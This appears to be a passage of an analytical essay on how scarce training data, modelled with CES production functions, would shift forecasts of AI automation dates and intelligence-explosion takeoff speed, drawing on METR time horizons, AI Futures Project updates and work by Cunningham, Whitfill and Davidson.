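| σ = 0.75 | 2.7 years | 2.3 years |
| σ = 0.5 | 4.0 years | 1.0 year |
| Leontief | 5.0 years | None |

A low σ makes the compute-only forecast less accurate when data is scarce and more accurate when compute is scarce. So someone who knows only that σ is low can't tell whether a compute-only date is too early or too late, or even whether it's badly wrong.

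### Tasks with different needs

The next example uses the task-based formula and divides all tasks into five equal groups, each with its own threshold and growth in environments. Compute grows fourfold a year and serves every group, σ is 0.5, and the weights are equal. The fields and numbers are illustrative.

| Group of tasks | Threshold θ | Yearly growth in environments | Years if compute alone counts | Years with both inputs |
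|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software bugs | 10 | 4-fold | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Analyzing data | 30 | 3-fold | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Financial modeling | 100 | 2.5-fold | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Drafting legal documents | 300 | 2-fold | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| Running a department | 1,000 | 1.5-fold | 5.0 | 15.3 |

The date when AI can do the first fifth of tasks doesn't change, but the date when it can do all of them moves by ten years. Averaging growth rates across fields would hide most of this change. If every group's environments grew at the average rate of about 2.5-fold a year, AI could do the last group of tasks after 6.9 years instead of 15.3.

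The result depends on the assumption that the hardest tasks also have the slowest-growing data. That seems likely, because a program can check a bug fix in seconds, while the results of managing a department take months to appear and are hard to grade. But if skills transfer well from coding to management, the last automation date would come much sooner.

There is some evidence that easily graded tasks come first. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) reports that METR's time horizon, the length of task that models complete with a 50% success rate, was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days historically. Greenblatt called this perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps, which is a modest gain for the kind of work that suits reinforcement learning best. The post also looks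 back at arguments for very fast progress in 2025, especially on programming tasks that are easy to verify. Those arguments suggested that models might manage 8-hour tasks by August because labs were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks because a program must be able to judge each attempt a success or a failure. OpenAI's internal data covers messier research work. In that data, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's AI systems could do at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend implied.

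The multi-input model predicts this for work that is hard to grade, but a shortage of training data is only one possible explanation. Another is that real projects depend on context that a benchmark task supplies in full. The period was also only four months, and Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic.

*GATE* doesn't allow for such differences. Epoch AI lists as one of the model's limitations that tasks may vary in how easy they are to automate, for instance between routine and non-routine work. A modeler who applies *GATE*'s rule to both the first and last fifth of tasks assumes that they need the same mix of inputs.

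### How the AI Futures forecasts treat data

In December 2025, Lifland set his median for the Automated Coder at mid-2032, a year and a half later than the AI Futures Model's. He didn't say how much of the difference came from possible data bottlenecks and how much from unknown flaws in the model.

Data was probably the smaller part, since he expected it to lengthen timelines "a bit" and thought it might be less of a bottleneck than the model assumes. He had a precedent for allowing for unknown flaws. According to AI Futures Project, the group's previous model predicted a similar milestone for December 2028, but his own median was 2030, which he later thought looked more accurate.

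In the worked example, under Cobb-Douglas, data growth would have to fall from 2-fold to about 1.24-fold a year to lengthen a five-year wait to six and a half years. Data would have to slow that much to explain Lifland's whole adjustment.

New evidence soon moved the forecasts more than the adjustment had. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Lifland's median from early 2032 to mid-2030, and Daniel Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028. Both modelers now estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80%-reliability time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* moved the dates slightly earlier again. Lifland repeated his point about data, and the group wrote that treating training compute as a single number that determines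 capability "seems increasingly fraught".

The largest revision came on November 10. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI so good at research that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give it up. The group revised its forecasts mainly because METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was happening at about twice its historical rate, largely due to AI's contribution. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of the group's model.

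Outsiders can't use METR's report to find out whether data is limiting Anthropic's progress. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR reported observing no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the redacted evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

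With dates this close, a fixed delay of a year and a half would be longer than the entire wait, so a modeler can't carry it over. Scarce data delays distant milestones more than near ones. In the worked example with σ = 0.5, it adds 0.9 years to the 10-fold rise and 4.0 years to the 1,000-fold rise. A modeler should therefore adjust the growth rate of data and recalculate the date instead of adding a fixed delay.

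### What slower compute growth would do

Nobody has published automation dates from a model with separate compute and data inputs. The closest comparison is a forecast of what happens when compute itself slows down. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that METR's time horizon depends on effective compute, and that experiment compute alone drives improvements in efficiency. If training compute and experiment compute both grow at rate g, then in the long run

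growth rate of the time horizon = ε·(1 + λ/β)·g

Here ε, estimated at about 0.45, is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by one percent. The parameter λ measures the returns to experiment compute, and β measures how much harder further improvements become. Since the formula multiplies g by a constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. With human researchers added to the model, the same slowdown cuts the horizon's growth by about 45%.

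They applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows around 2028. A one-month time horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them must happen after the slowdown.

The delays are also sensitive to diminishing returns. When Whitfill and colleagues let the benefit of extra compute fall as compute grows, the delay to a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven. The dates themselves are less useful now, because they start from a seven-month doubling time, and the model rules out the kind of AI-driven acceleration that METR has since reported.

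In one test, Whitfill and colleagues compared models in the Llama 3.1 family, which range from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters but were all pretrained on the same text, so compute grew while data stayed fixed. The time horizon rose with compute, then leveled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers suspected an imbalance between parameters and text, so they replaced each model's compute with the amount a balanced run would need to reach the same loss. This raised the R² of the fit from 0.906 to 0.949 across the Llama models and a second family, Qwen 2.5. The improvement is consistent with a data shortage in the largest models, but it comes from only two families.

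A compute slowdown also delays automation less if data is already the scarce input. If compute growth in the worked example falls from 4-fold to 2-fold a year while data still grows 2-fold, every formula gives 10.0 years for a 1,000-fold rise. The slowdown adds 5.0 years if compute alone counts, 3.3 years under Cobb-Douglas, and only 1.0 year if σ is 0.5. A one-number model can therefore predict automation too early and overestimate the delay from losing chips.

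### Counting a data shortage twice

METR plots each model's time horizon against its release date. Labs were buying data and building environments during that period, so the slope of the trend already includes whatever those purchases contributed. Whitfill and colleagues think it plausible that the ratio of data to parameters stayed roughly constant in METR's sample. Extrapolating the trend means assuming that data will keep growing as it has, so a forecaster who then lowers the projection because data grows more slowly than compute may be counting the same shortage twice.

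The mistake is easy to make when converting a threshold. Suppose capability follows the Cobb-Douglas version of the worked example, so it has been growing 2.8-fold a year, and extrapolating the trend correctly puts a milestone 6.6 years away. Compute will have grown 10,000-fold by then, so the threshold in a one-number model is 10,000. Data will have grown only 100-fold, so in the two-input formula the same milestone is a capability of 1,000. A forecaster who adds data to the formula but keeps the threshold at 10,000 gets 8.9 years. The extra 2.2 years come entirely from double counting, since the future supply of data hasn't changed.

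What justifies a later date is a change from the past. Under Cobb-Douglas, the growth rate of capability changes by

s_D · (future growth rate of data − past growth rate of data)

where s_D is data's weight and the growth rates are in logarithms. If data growth slows from 2-fold to 1.5-fold a year, capability grows 2.4-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold, and the milestone moves from 6.6 years to 7.7.

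The same logic applies to trends in how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a speed-up of 2 times at the time and 20 times for an Automated Coder, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months. The excess takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, so the date is around May 2028. This calculation has no term for data, but the doubling time would have been different if labs had bought less data.

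Brendan Halstead, another of the modelers, makes the point about a different possible bottleneck, the judgment and trustworthiness of AI coders. According to AI Futures Project, he reasons that weaknesses in these areas have already limited the speed-up, so the trend should already reflect them. But the trend may slow later if judgment and trustworthiness complement technical skill and can't improve as quickly.

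In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, their scenario of rapid AI development. At that pace, the scenario's transition from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They then allowed for slower progress because they expected training compute and human labor to grow more slowly than in the past. Forecasts should correct for data in the same way, by allowing for slower progress if data is expected to grow more slowly than it has.

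Halstead's exception matters for data when σ is below 1. Capability growth then slows even if compute and data both keep growing at their old rates, because the scarcer input has a greater effect on capability growth each year. With σ = 0.5, the worked example's 1,000-fold rise takes 9.0 years rather than the 6.6 found by extrapolating the base year's growth rate, and none of the difference comes from double counting.

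But the same formula implies that if compute and data had grown at these rates in the three years before the base year, capability growth would have slowed from 3.7-fold to 2.8-fold a year over that period. METR's trend has instead become steeper since 2024. Either σ isn't that low, or something else hid the effect of scarce data, perhaps the rapid increase in reinforcement learning, which Kokotajlo thinks labs can't sustain.

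## Adding the research feedback loop and computing takeoff speed

The worked example of automation dates assumed that AI progress affects neither compute nor data. Takeoff models add the research feedback loop. Scarce data can weaken this loop by limiting how much a better algorithm improves the next model.

### The acceleration condition

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if growth keeps speeding up while human labor, compute and other outside inputs stay the same. For algorithmic efficiency A, this means the percentage gain increases every year. The absolute gain per year must therefore rise by more than one percent for each one percent rise in A.

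Better algorithms affect later improvements in two ways. Existing algorithms can make new ones easier or harder to find, even if AI capability doesn't change. Let e be the percentage by which the yearly gain rises through this direct effect when A rises by one percent. Better algorithms also raise capability Y by s percent, and each extra percent of capability raises the yearly gain by c percent. Growth accelerates if

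e + c·s > 1

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, e is well below 1, because new ideas get harder to find. When e is below 1, the condition is equivalent to

c·s/(1 − e) > 1

The left-hand side is the loop strength. If it is below 1 and outside inputs don't grow, progress continues but each year's percentage gain is smaller than the last.

### What a fixed stock of data does to the loop

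Suppose capability is a CES function of effective compute, A·T, and data D:

Y = [a(A·T)^ρ + (1−a)D^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The percentage by which capability rises when A rises by one percent is then

s = a(A·T)^ρ / [a(A·T)^ρ + (1−a)D^ρ]

The quantity s is also the share of the training budget that a cost-minimizing lab spends on compute. In a one-number model, s is always 1. But if σ is below 1 and data doesn't grow, s falls toward 0 as algorithms improve, and the loop strength falls with it.

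For example, let every input start at 1 with equal weights, and let ρ = −1/3, so σ is 0.75. Let e = 0 and c = 2.4. Since s starts at one half, the loop strength starts at 1.2. With training compute and data fixed,

s = A^(−1/3) / (A^(−1/3) + 1)

The loop strength reaches 1 when s has fallen to 1/2.4, or 0.417, which happens when A has risen by a factor of 1.4³, or about 2.7. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the acceleration ends in less than a year, after capability has risen only 1.6-fold.

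The growth rate of capability peaks even sooner, because it is s times the growth rate of A. In this example, it peaks when A has risen by only 16%.

For a starting loop strength of Λ₀ and a starting compute share of s₀, the rise in A before acceleration stops is

[(Λ₀ − s₀)/(1 − s₀)]^(σ/(1−σ))

The table uses equal starting shares.

| Starting loop strength | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
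| 1.2 | 1.4-fold | 2.7-fold | 5.4-fold |
| 1.5 | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| 2 | 3-fold | 27-fold | 243-fold |
| 3 | 5-fold | 125-fold | 3,125-fold |

A loop that barely exceeds the threshold soon stops accelerating at any of these values of σ, but a strong loop could carry AI past most milestones before that happens. The result also depends on data's weight. If compute starts with three quarters of the budget instead of half, the 2.7-fold rise becomes 5.8-fold.

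These figures assume that c stays constant. It could rise as AI learns to do more of the research, which would offset the fall in s. But c would have to double each time s halved just to keep the loop strength constant.

### Algorithms that save data as well as compute

Some algorithms let a model learn more from each example. Let φ (phi) be the percentage by which data efficiency rises when compute efficiency rises by one percent. Better algorithms then raise capability by

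s + φ·(1−s)

percent for each percent increase in A. This can't fall below φ however scarce data becomes. The next table keeps σ at 0.75 and sets c so that the loop strength starts at 1.2 in every row.

| φ | Rise in A before acceleration stops |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7-fold |
| 0.25 | 9.8-fold |
| 0.5 | 729-fold |
| Above 0.71 | Never stops |

So acceleration can continue even if algorithms save data more slowly than they save compute. If φ is 1, the loop strength stays at 1.2 forever, as in a one-number model.

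The evidence on φ is weak. Ho and colleagues found that past progress mostly reduced the need for data, which would make φ high, but their finding could equally reflect better data. A modeler should run the forecast with several values of both φ and σ.

### Data that AI or its revenue produces

AI progress may also increase the supply of data. More capable models can build more environments, and they earn revenue that pays for experts. Cunningham and colleagues include the revenue effect in a version of their model with economic loops, where revenue also buys training compute, experiment compute and the inference compute that runs AI researchers.

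Let ψ (psi) be the percentage by which the yearly production of new data rises when capability rises by one percent. If all compute stays fixed, their general condition becomes

c·s/(1 − e) + ψ·(1 − s) > 1

As data gets scarcer, s falls and the first term shrinks, but the second term grows because each new piece of data becomes more valuable.

Revenue growth gives a rough value for ψ. Cunningham and colleagues cite AI companies' revenue as growing about threefold a year. If effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, ψ is ln 3/ln 13.5, or about 0.4. This could be too high for data purchases alone, because revenue also grows for reasons other than capability, such as wider adoption, and higher revenue may bid up experts' pay. AI-built environments would raise ψ.

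With ψ at 0.4, the left-hand side of the condition starts at 1.4 in the example and falls below 1 only after effective compute has outgrown data about 13-fold, instead of 2.7-fold. If ψ is above 1, acceleration can continue however scarce data gets. But economic loops take time, since a lab has to earn the money, hire the experts and wait for their work. Cunningham and colleagues leave these loops out of their calibration partly because they expect them to be slower than the research loop.

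### Takeoff speed with scarce data

The condition gives the direction of growth but not the time it takes. To find that, a modeler has to simulate the loop. In the example with e = 0 and c = 2.4, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is

g_A = ln 3 · Y^2.4 / A

so algorithms start out improving threefold a year. A spreadsheet can calculate Y from the current A and D, use this formula to update A, and repeat in small time steps. The table gives the number of years until capability reaches three milestones, with training compute and all other research inputs fixed.

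| Growth in data | σ | 2-fold rise | 4-fold rise | 7-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| None | 0.75 | 1.3 | 4.3 | 110 |
| 1.2-fold a year | 1 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 1.2-fold a year | 0.75 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 2-fold a year | 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 2-fold a year | 0.75 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

If we measure takeoff from the 2-fold rise to the 7-fold rise, it lasts about 1.4 years under Cobb-Douglas with fixed data. With σ at 0.75, it lasts more than a century, because capability is approaching its ceiling of 8. Someone who observed only the 2-fold rise would see a difference of three months between the two cases.

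Even slow growth in data removes most of this delay. At σ = 0.75, takeoff lasts about two years if data grows by 20% a year, and about nine months if data doubles each year. Forecasting takeoff speed therefore depends more on a good estimate of how fast data can grow during takeoff than on a precise value of σ. Takeoff length itself limits that growth, since experts have only one year to produce new data in a one-year takeoff.

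### Whether the loop is strong enough today

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of the loop strength from public figures, as the product of three factors:

- the return to research, which is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort
- the increase in research effort from one more ECI point
- the increase in ECI points from better algorithms.

For the first factor, they assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which gives a return of 1. For the third, they use about 6.5 ECI points per unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency. The product exceeds 1 if each ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research more than about 15% more productive.

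They estimate that each point actually raised productivity by about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase spread evenly over 16 points comes to 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold increase.

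The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. It also measures help with people's own tasks. The effect on research as a whole should be smaller, because research needs compute as well as labor. For both reasons, 9% overestimates the average.

But the current value could be above the average. Suppose the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last 4 doubled it again. The average is still 9% per point, but the last 4 points added about 19% each, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the returns have been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

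METR's later estimate that progress at Anthropic had reached about twice its historical rate doesn't settle this. Anthropic's staff and compute were growing too, and a loop too weak to sustain itself still amplifies growth from outside inputs. In the long run, a loop strength of 0.5 doubles the growth that those inputs would produce without the loop.

Spending shares offer a second way to estimate the research factor. If a lab minimizes costs, the factor is the share of its research budget that it spends on running AI researchers, multiplied by what a more capable AI researcher is worth compared with more copies. Cunningham and colleagues put this relative value at 0.15 to 0.3 per ECI point. To reach the threshold, a lab would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers if the value is 0.3, and all of it if the value is 0.15. They found no public data on the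 actual share, although it has risen steeply at OpenAI.

### Correcting the calibration for data

The calibration treats capability as a function of effective compute alone, so its threefold growth in efficiency includes gains from better data, some of which came from outside the research loop. If data supplied half of the efficiency gain and all of that data came from outside the loop, research produced only the other half, so the return to research halves and the threshold doubles.

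Epoch AI objects in the other direction that some analyses of the feedback loop underestimate software progress. Its own best guess of tenfold a year would raise the return to research from 1 to 2.1. The table shows how much research effort must increase per ECI point under both efficiency estimates, if effort still triples each year.

| Yearly gain in measured efficiency | No gain from outside data | Half from outside data | Three quarters from outside data |
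|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15% | 31% | 62% |
| 10-fold | 7% | 15% | 29% |

The 9% estimate exceeds the threshold only if efficiency grows tenfold a year and little of the gain comes from outside data. The right-hand columns probably exclude too much, because researchers developed many of the filters that improved pretraining text, and AI could take over that work. There is a better case for excluding data that experts were paid to write.

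The figure of 6.5 may also be too high. If the labs that used more compute also used more data, the slope of capability against compute includes part of data's contribution. Epoch AI adds that some algorithms save more compute at larger scales, so better algorithms may help less when compute stops growing. Correcting for either effect would raise the threshold further.

### Narrow and broad capability

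AI research can accelerate without other work accelerating too. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which raises economic output, and only narrow capability enters the research feedback loop.

A lab could have plenty of data for optimizing code and very little for managing a hospital. To represent this, a modeler can keep the narrow loop strength at 1.2 and make broad capability a CES function of effective compute and a fixed stock of other data. With equal weights and σ = 0.75, broad capability accelerates until A has risen about 3.4-fold. Its growth then slows, even though algorithms keep improving ever faster, and broad capability can never exceed 8 times its starting level.

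Takeoff speed then depends on which milestones the forecaster chooses. The time from partial to full automation of AI research could be short, while the time from 20% to 100% of all cognitive tasks stays long. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to show up mainly in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics. They also allow for spillovers, since a narrow system might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which would raise φ and reduce the shortage of data for everything else.

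### Bottlenecks inside research

Scarce research inputs reduce c just as scarce training data reduces s. If AI labor increases but experiment compute doesn't, each further 1% increase in AI labor raises research output by less. The two reductions multiply, so halving both c and s cuts a loop strength of 1.2 to 0.3.

The AI Futures Model calculates research speed in stages. It combines coding tasks in a CES function with ρ = −2, or σ = 1/3, so unfinished tasks quickly hold up the rest. Because people and AI systems working in parallel duplicate effort, it raises coding labor to the power 0.5, so four times the labor counts as twice as much. It then combines the result with experiment compute to get "experiment throughput", with ρ ≈ −0.155, or σ ≈ 0.87.

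With experiment compute fixed, throughput has a ceiling, and the modelers are very unsure how high it is. Their 90% interval for how much unlimited coding labor would speed up research is 2-fold to 201-fold. If ρ is fixed at −0.155, those two values correspond to weights of 0.90 and 0.44 on experiment compute, so uncertainty about the weight alone could account for the whole range.

Research taste is not subject to this ceiling, because the AI Futures Model multiplies throughput by taste, so doubling taste doubles research effort however scarce compute is. Taste alone can sustain an acceleration if each doubling of effective compute raises taste enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. With Lifland's original settings, this happened in 38% of simulations. The median simulation took five years to go from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, while his own median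 estimate was two years.

That calculation assumes that taste rises with effective compute even if the amount of data doesn't. But labs have little data that demonstrates taste. If taste depends on such data, each doubling of effective compute should improve taste less as the data gets scarcer.

Some evidence suggests that extra AI labor already has diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 per 1% of speed-up. An AI agent found improvements cheaply at first, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. This is one agent run on one well-studied problem, so it is only weak evidence about the value of c across all AI research.

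### When AI must improve in two ways at once

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* makes acceleration depend on two kinds of progress. AI has to learn a larger share of research tasks, and it has to do more of each task per unit of compute. The model describes both with the level of technology A, which here covers AI technology as a whole. As A rises, the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ), and output per unit of compute grows in proportion to A^η. Technology improves according to

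yearly gain in A ∝ R^λ · A^(1−β)

where R is research output, λ allows for duplicated effort, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With human labor and compute fixed, acceleration is self-sustaining only if

λη > β and λμ > (1−σ)β

If the first condition fails, AI labor grows too slowly to keep up with the rising difficulty of research. A fixed number of chips then has to cover more and more tasks. If the second fails, AI labor becomes abundant but the remaining human tasks hold back research.

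To estimate the second condition, the paper uses METR's time horizons and the human completion times of 96 tasks. It assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. It then fits a curve to the distribution of longer tasks. According to this curve, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and the paper attributes 46% of that growth to software.

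Dividing by the growth of research labor gives a return for each condition, and both returns have to exceed 1. The return is 3.45 on task coverage (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 on efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both conditions held in 49% of the paper's 200,000 random draws of all the uncertain inputs. The paper chose the input ranges to cover the published estimates, so the 49% is not a probability of acceleration.

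The result depends little on σ between research tasks. Even if tasks couldn't replace one another at all, the return on task coverage would be about 1.35, still above 1. A low σ matters less when the set of tasks that only humans can do is shrinking fast. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration happens, compared with 2% for σ. Acceleration occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

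The paper leaves out experiment compute, which it calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. It also has no separate input for training data, so the correction for outside data applies again. If half the software progress behind both returns came from outside data that then stopped growing, the return on efficiency would fall to about 0.5 and the return on task coverage to about 1.7. If three quarters did, both would be below 1. The model also assumes that horizons measured on automatically graded tasks apply to all research tasks, including those for which labs have little data.

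### Whether data limits slow takeoff or stop it

In a September 2026 note for Forethought, Davidson argues that data limits will slow an intelligence explosion but won't stop it from accelerating. He would be surprised if they made it take more than twice as long.

One limit he discusses is a "paradigm tax". AI models understand today's methods well because they were trained on millions of posts, tutorials and programs that use them. When AI invents a new method, no such material exists, so the next model may understand it less well than its predecessor understood the old one. AI could write the missing material, but that would take time and compute.

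His other main limit is the human-quality ceiling. He thinks each limit makes progress harder by roughly the same amount at every stage. Suppose the first step of an explosion takes 12 months and each later step takes 30% less time than the one before. All the steps together take 12/(1 − 0.7) = 40 months. If data problems make every step 50% longer, the total is 60 months, but each step is still 30% shorter than the last.

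This works only if the handicap is constant. If it grows by a factor h at each step, each step takes 0.7·h times as long as the last, and acceleration stops once h exceeds 1.43. In a CES function with fixed data, the handicap grows. In the takeoff table, lowering σ from 1 to 0.75 with no new data makes the first doubling of capability take 1.2 times as long and the second 3.5 times as long.

Davidson expects the handicap to stay constant across later stages because, once AI has passed the human level, human experts can't supply better data at any stage, and each new method starts without a body of writing about it. He also argues that an explosion doesn't need more and more data, because software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data. In the notation above, this amounts to assuming φ is close to 1. He expects AI to produce better data by thinking for longer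 and building its own environments, which would raise ψ. Either a φ close to 1 or this rise in ψ would be enough to keep the loop going.

Bradley and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have defended versions of the opposing view, that AI can become superhuman at most work only after people deploy it widely. On this view, AI can't get good at most tasks without practice, and labs don't have the data to practice on. For many tasks, nobody has recorded the relevant information, so an algorithm that learns more from each example doesn't help. Simulations don't solve the problem either if the AI systems building them can't tell what success looks like.

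Tom Reed, a former researcher at the institute GovAI, told Transformer that this applies to AI research too. Running huge computing clusters, designing experiments and coordinating many projects all take experience. He suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, AI would need months of recordings just to begin, and its first attempt would fail. He expects such delays to lengthen takeoff by several years.

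The two sides therefore disagree about whether AI can get what it needs for learning inside a data center. If it can, through better learning algorithms or data it generates, the handicap stays roughly constant and Davidson's conclusion follows. If it can't, data grows only as fast as people can collect it, and each round of better algorithms achieves less than the last.

Davidson's assumption is more plausible for AI research than for most other work. A lab can watch its models do research, see where they fail and write new training tasks for those weaknesses. It can also test a new algorithm within days. For other work, he relies on the claim that learning algorithms transfer well even when trained models don't. AlphaZero's algorithm learned both chess and Go, for example, though a model trained on one couldn't play the other. But both games have exact rules and allow unlimited practice,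 unlike most jobs.

The disagreement is also narrower than it looks, because Davidson accepts that data might significantly delay the automation of AI research, especially if reinforcement learning continues to transfer poorly between tasks. He expects a fast explosion only after that automation, and he expects AI to automate most work in competitive industries within about a year of the explosion's end. He also concedes that it's unclear how much better language models have become at learning from a given amount of data, and this is the main evidence needed to estimate φ.
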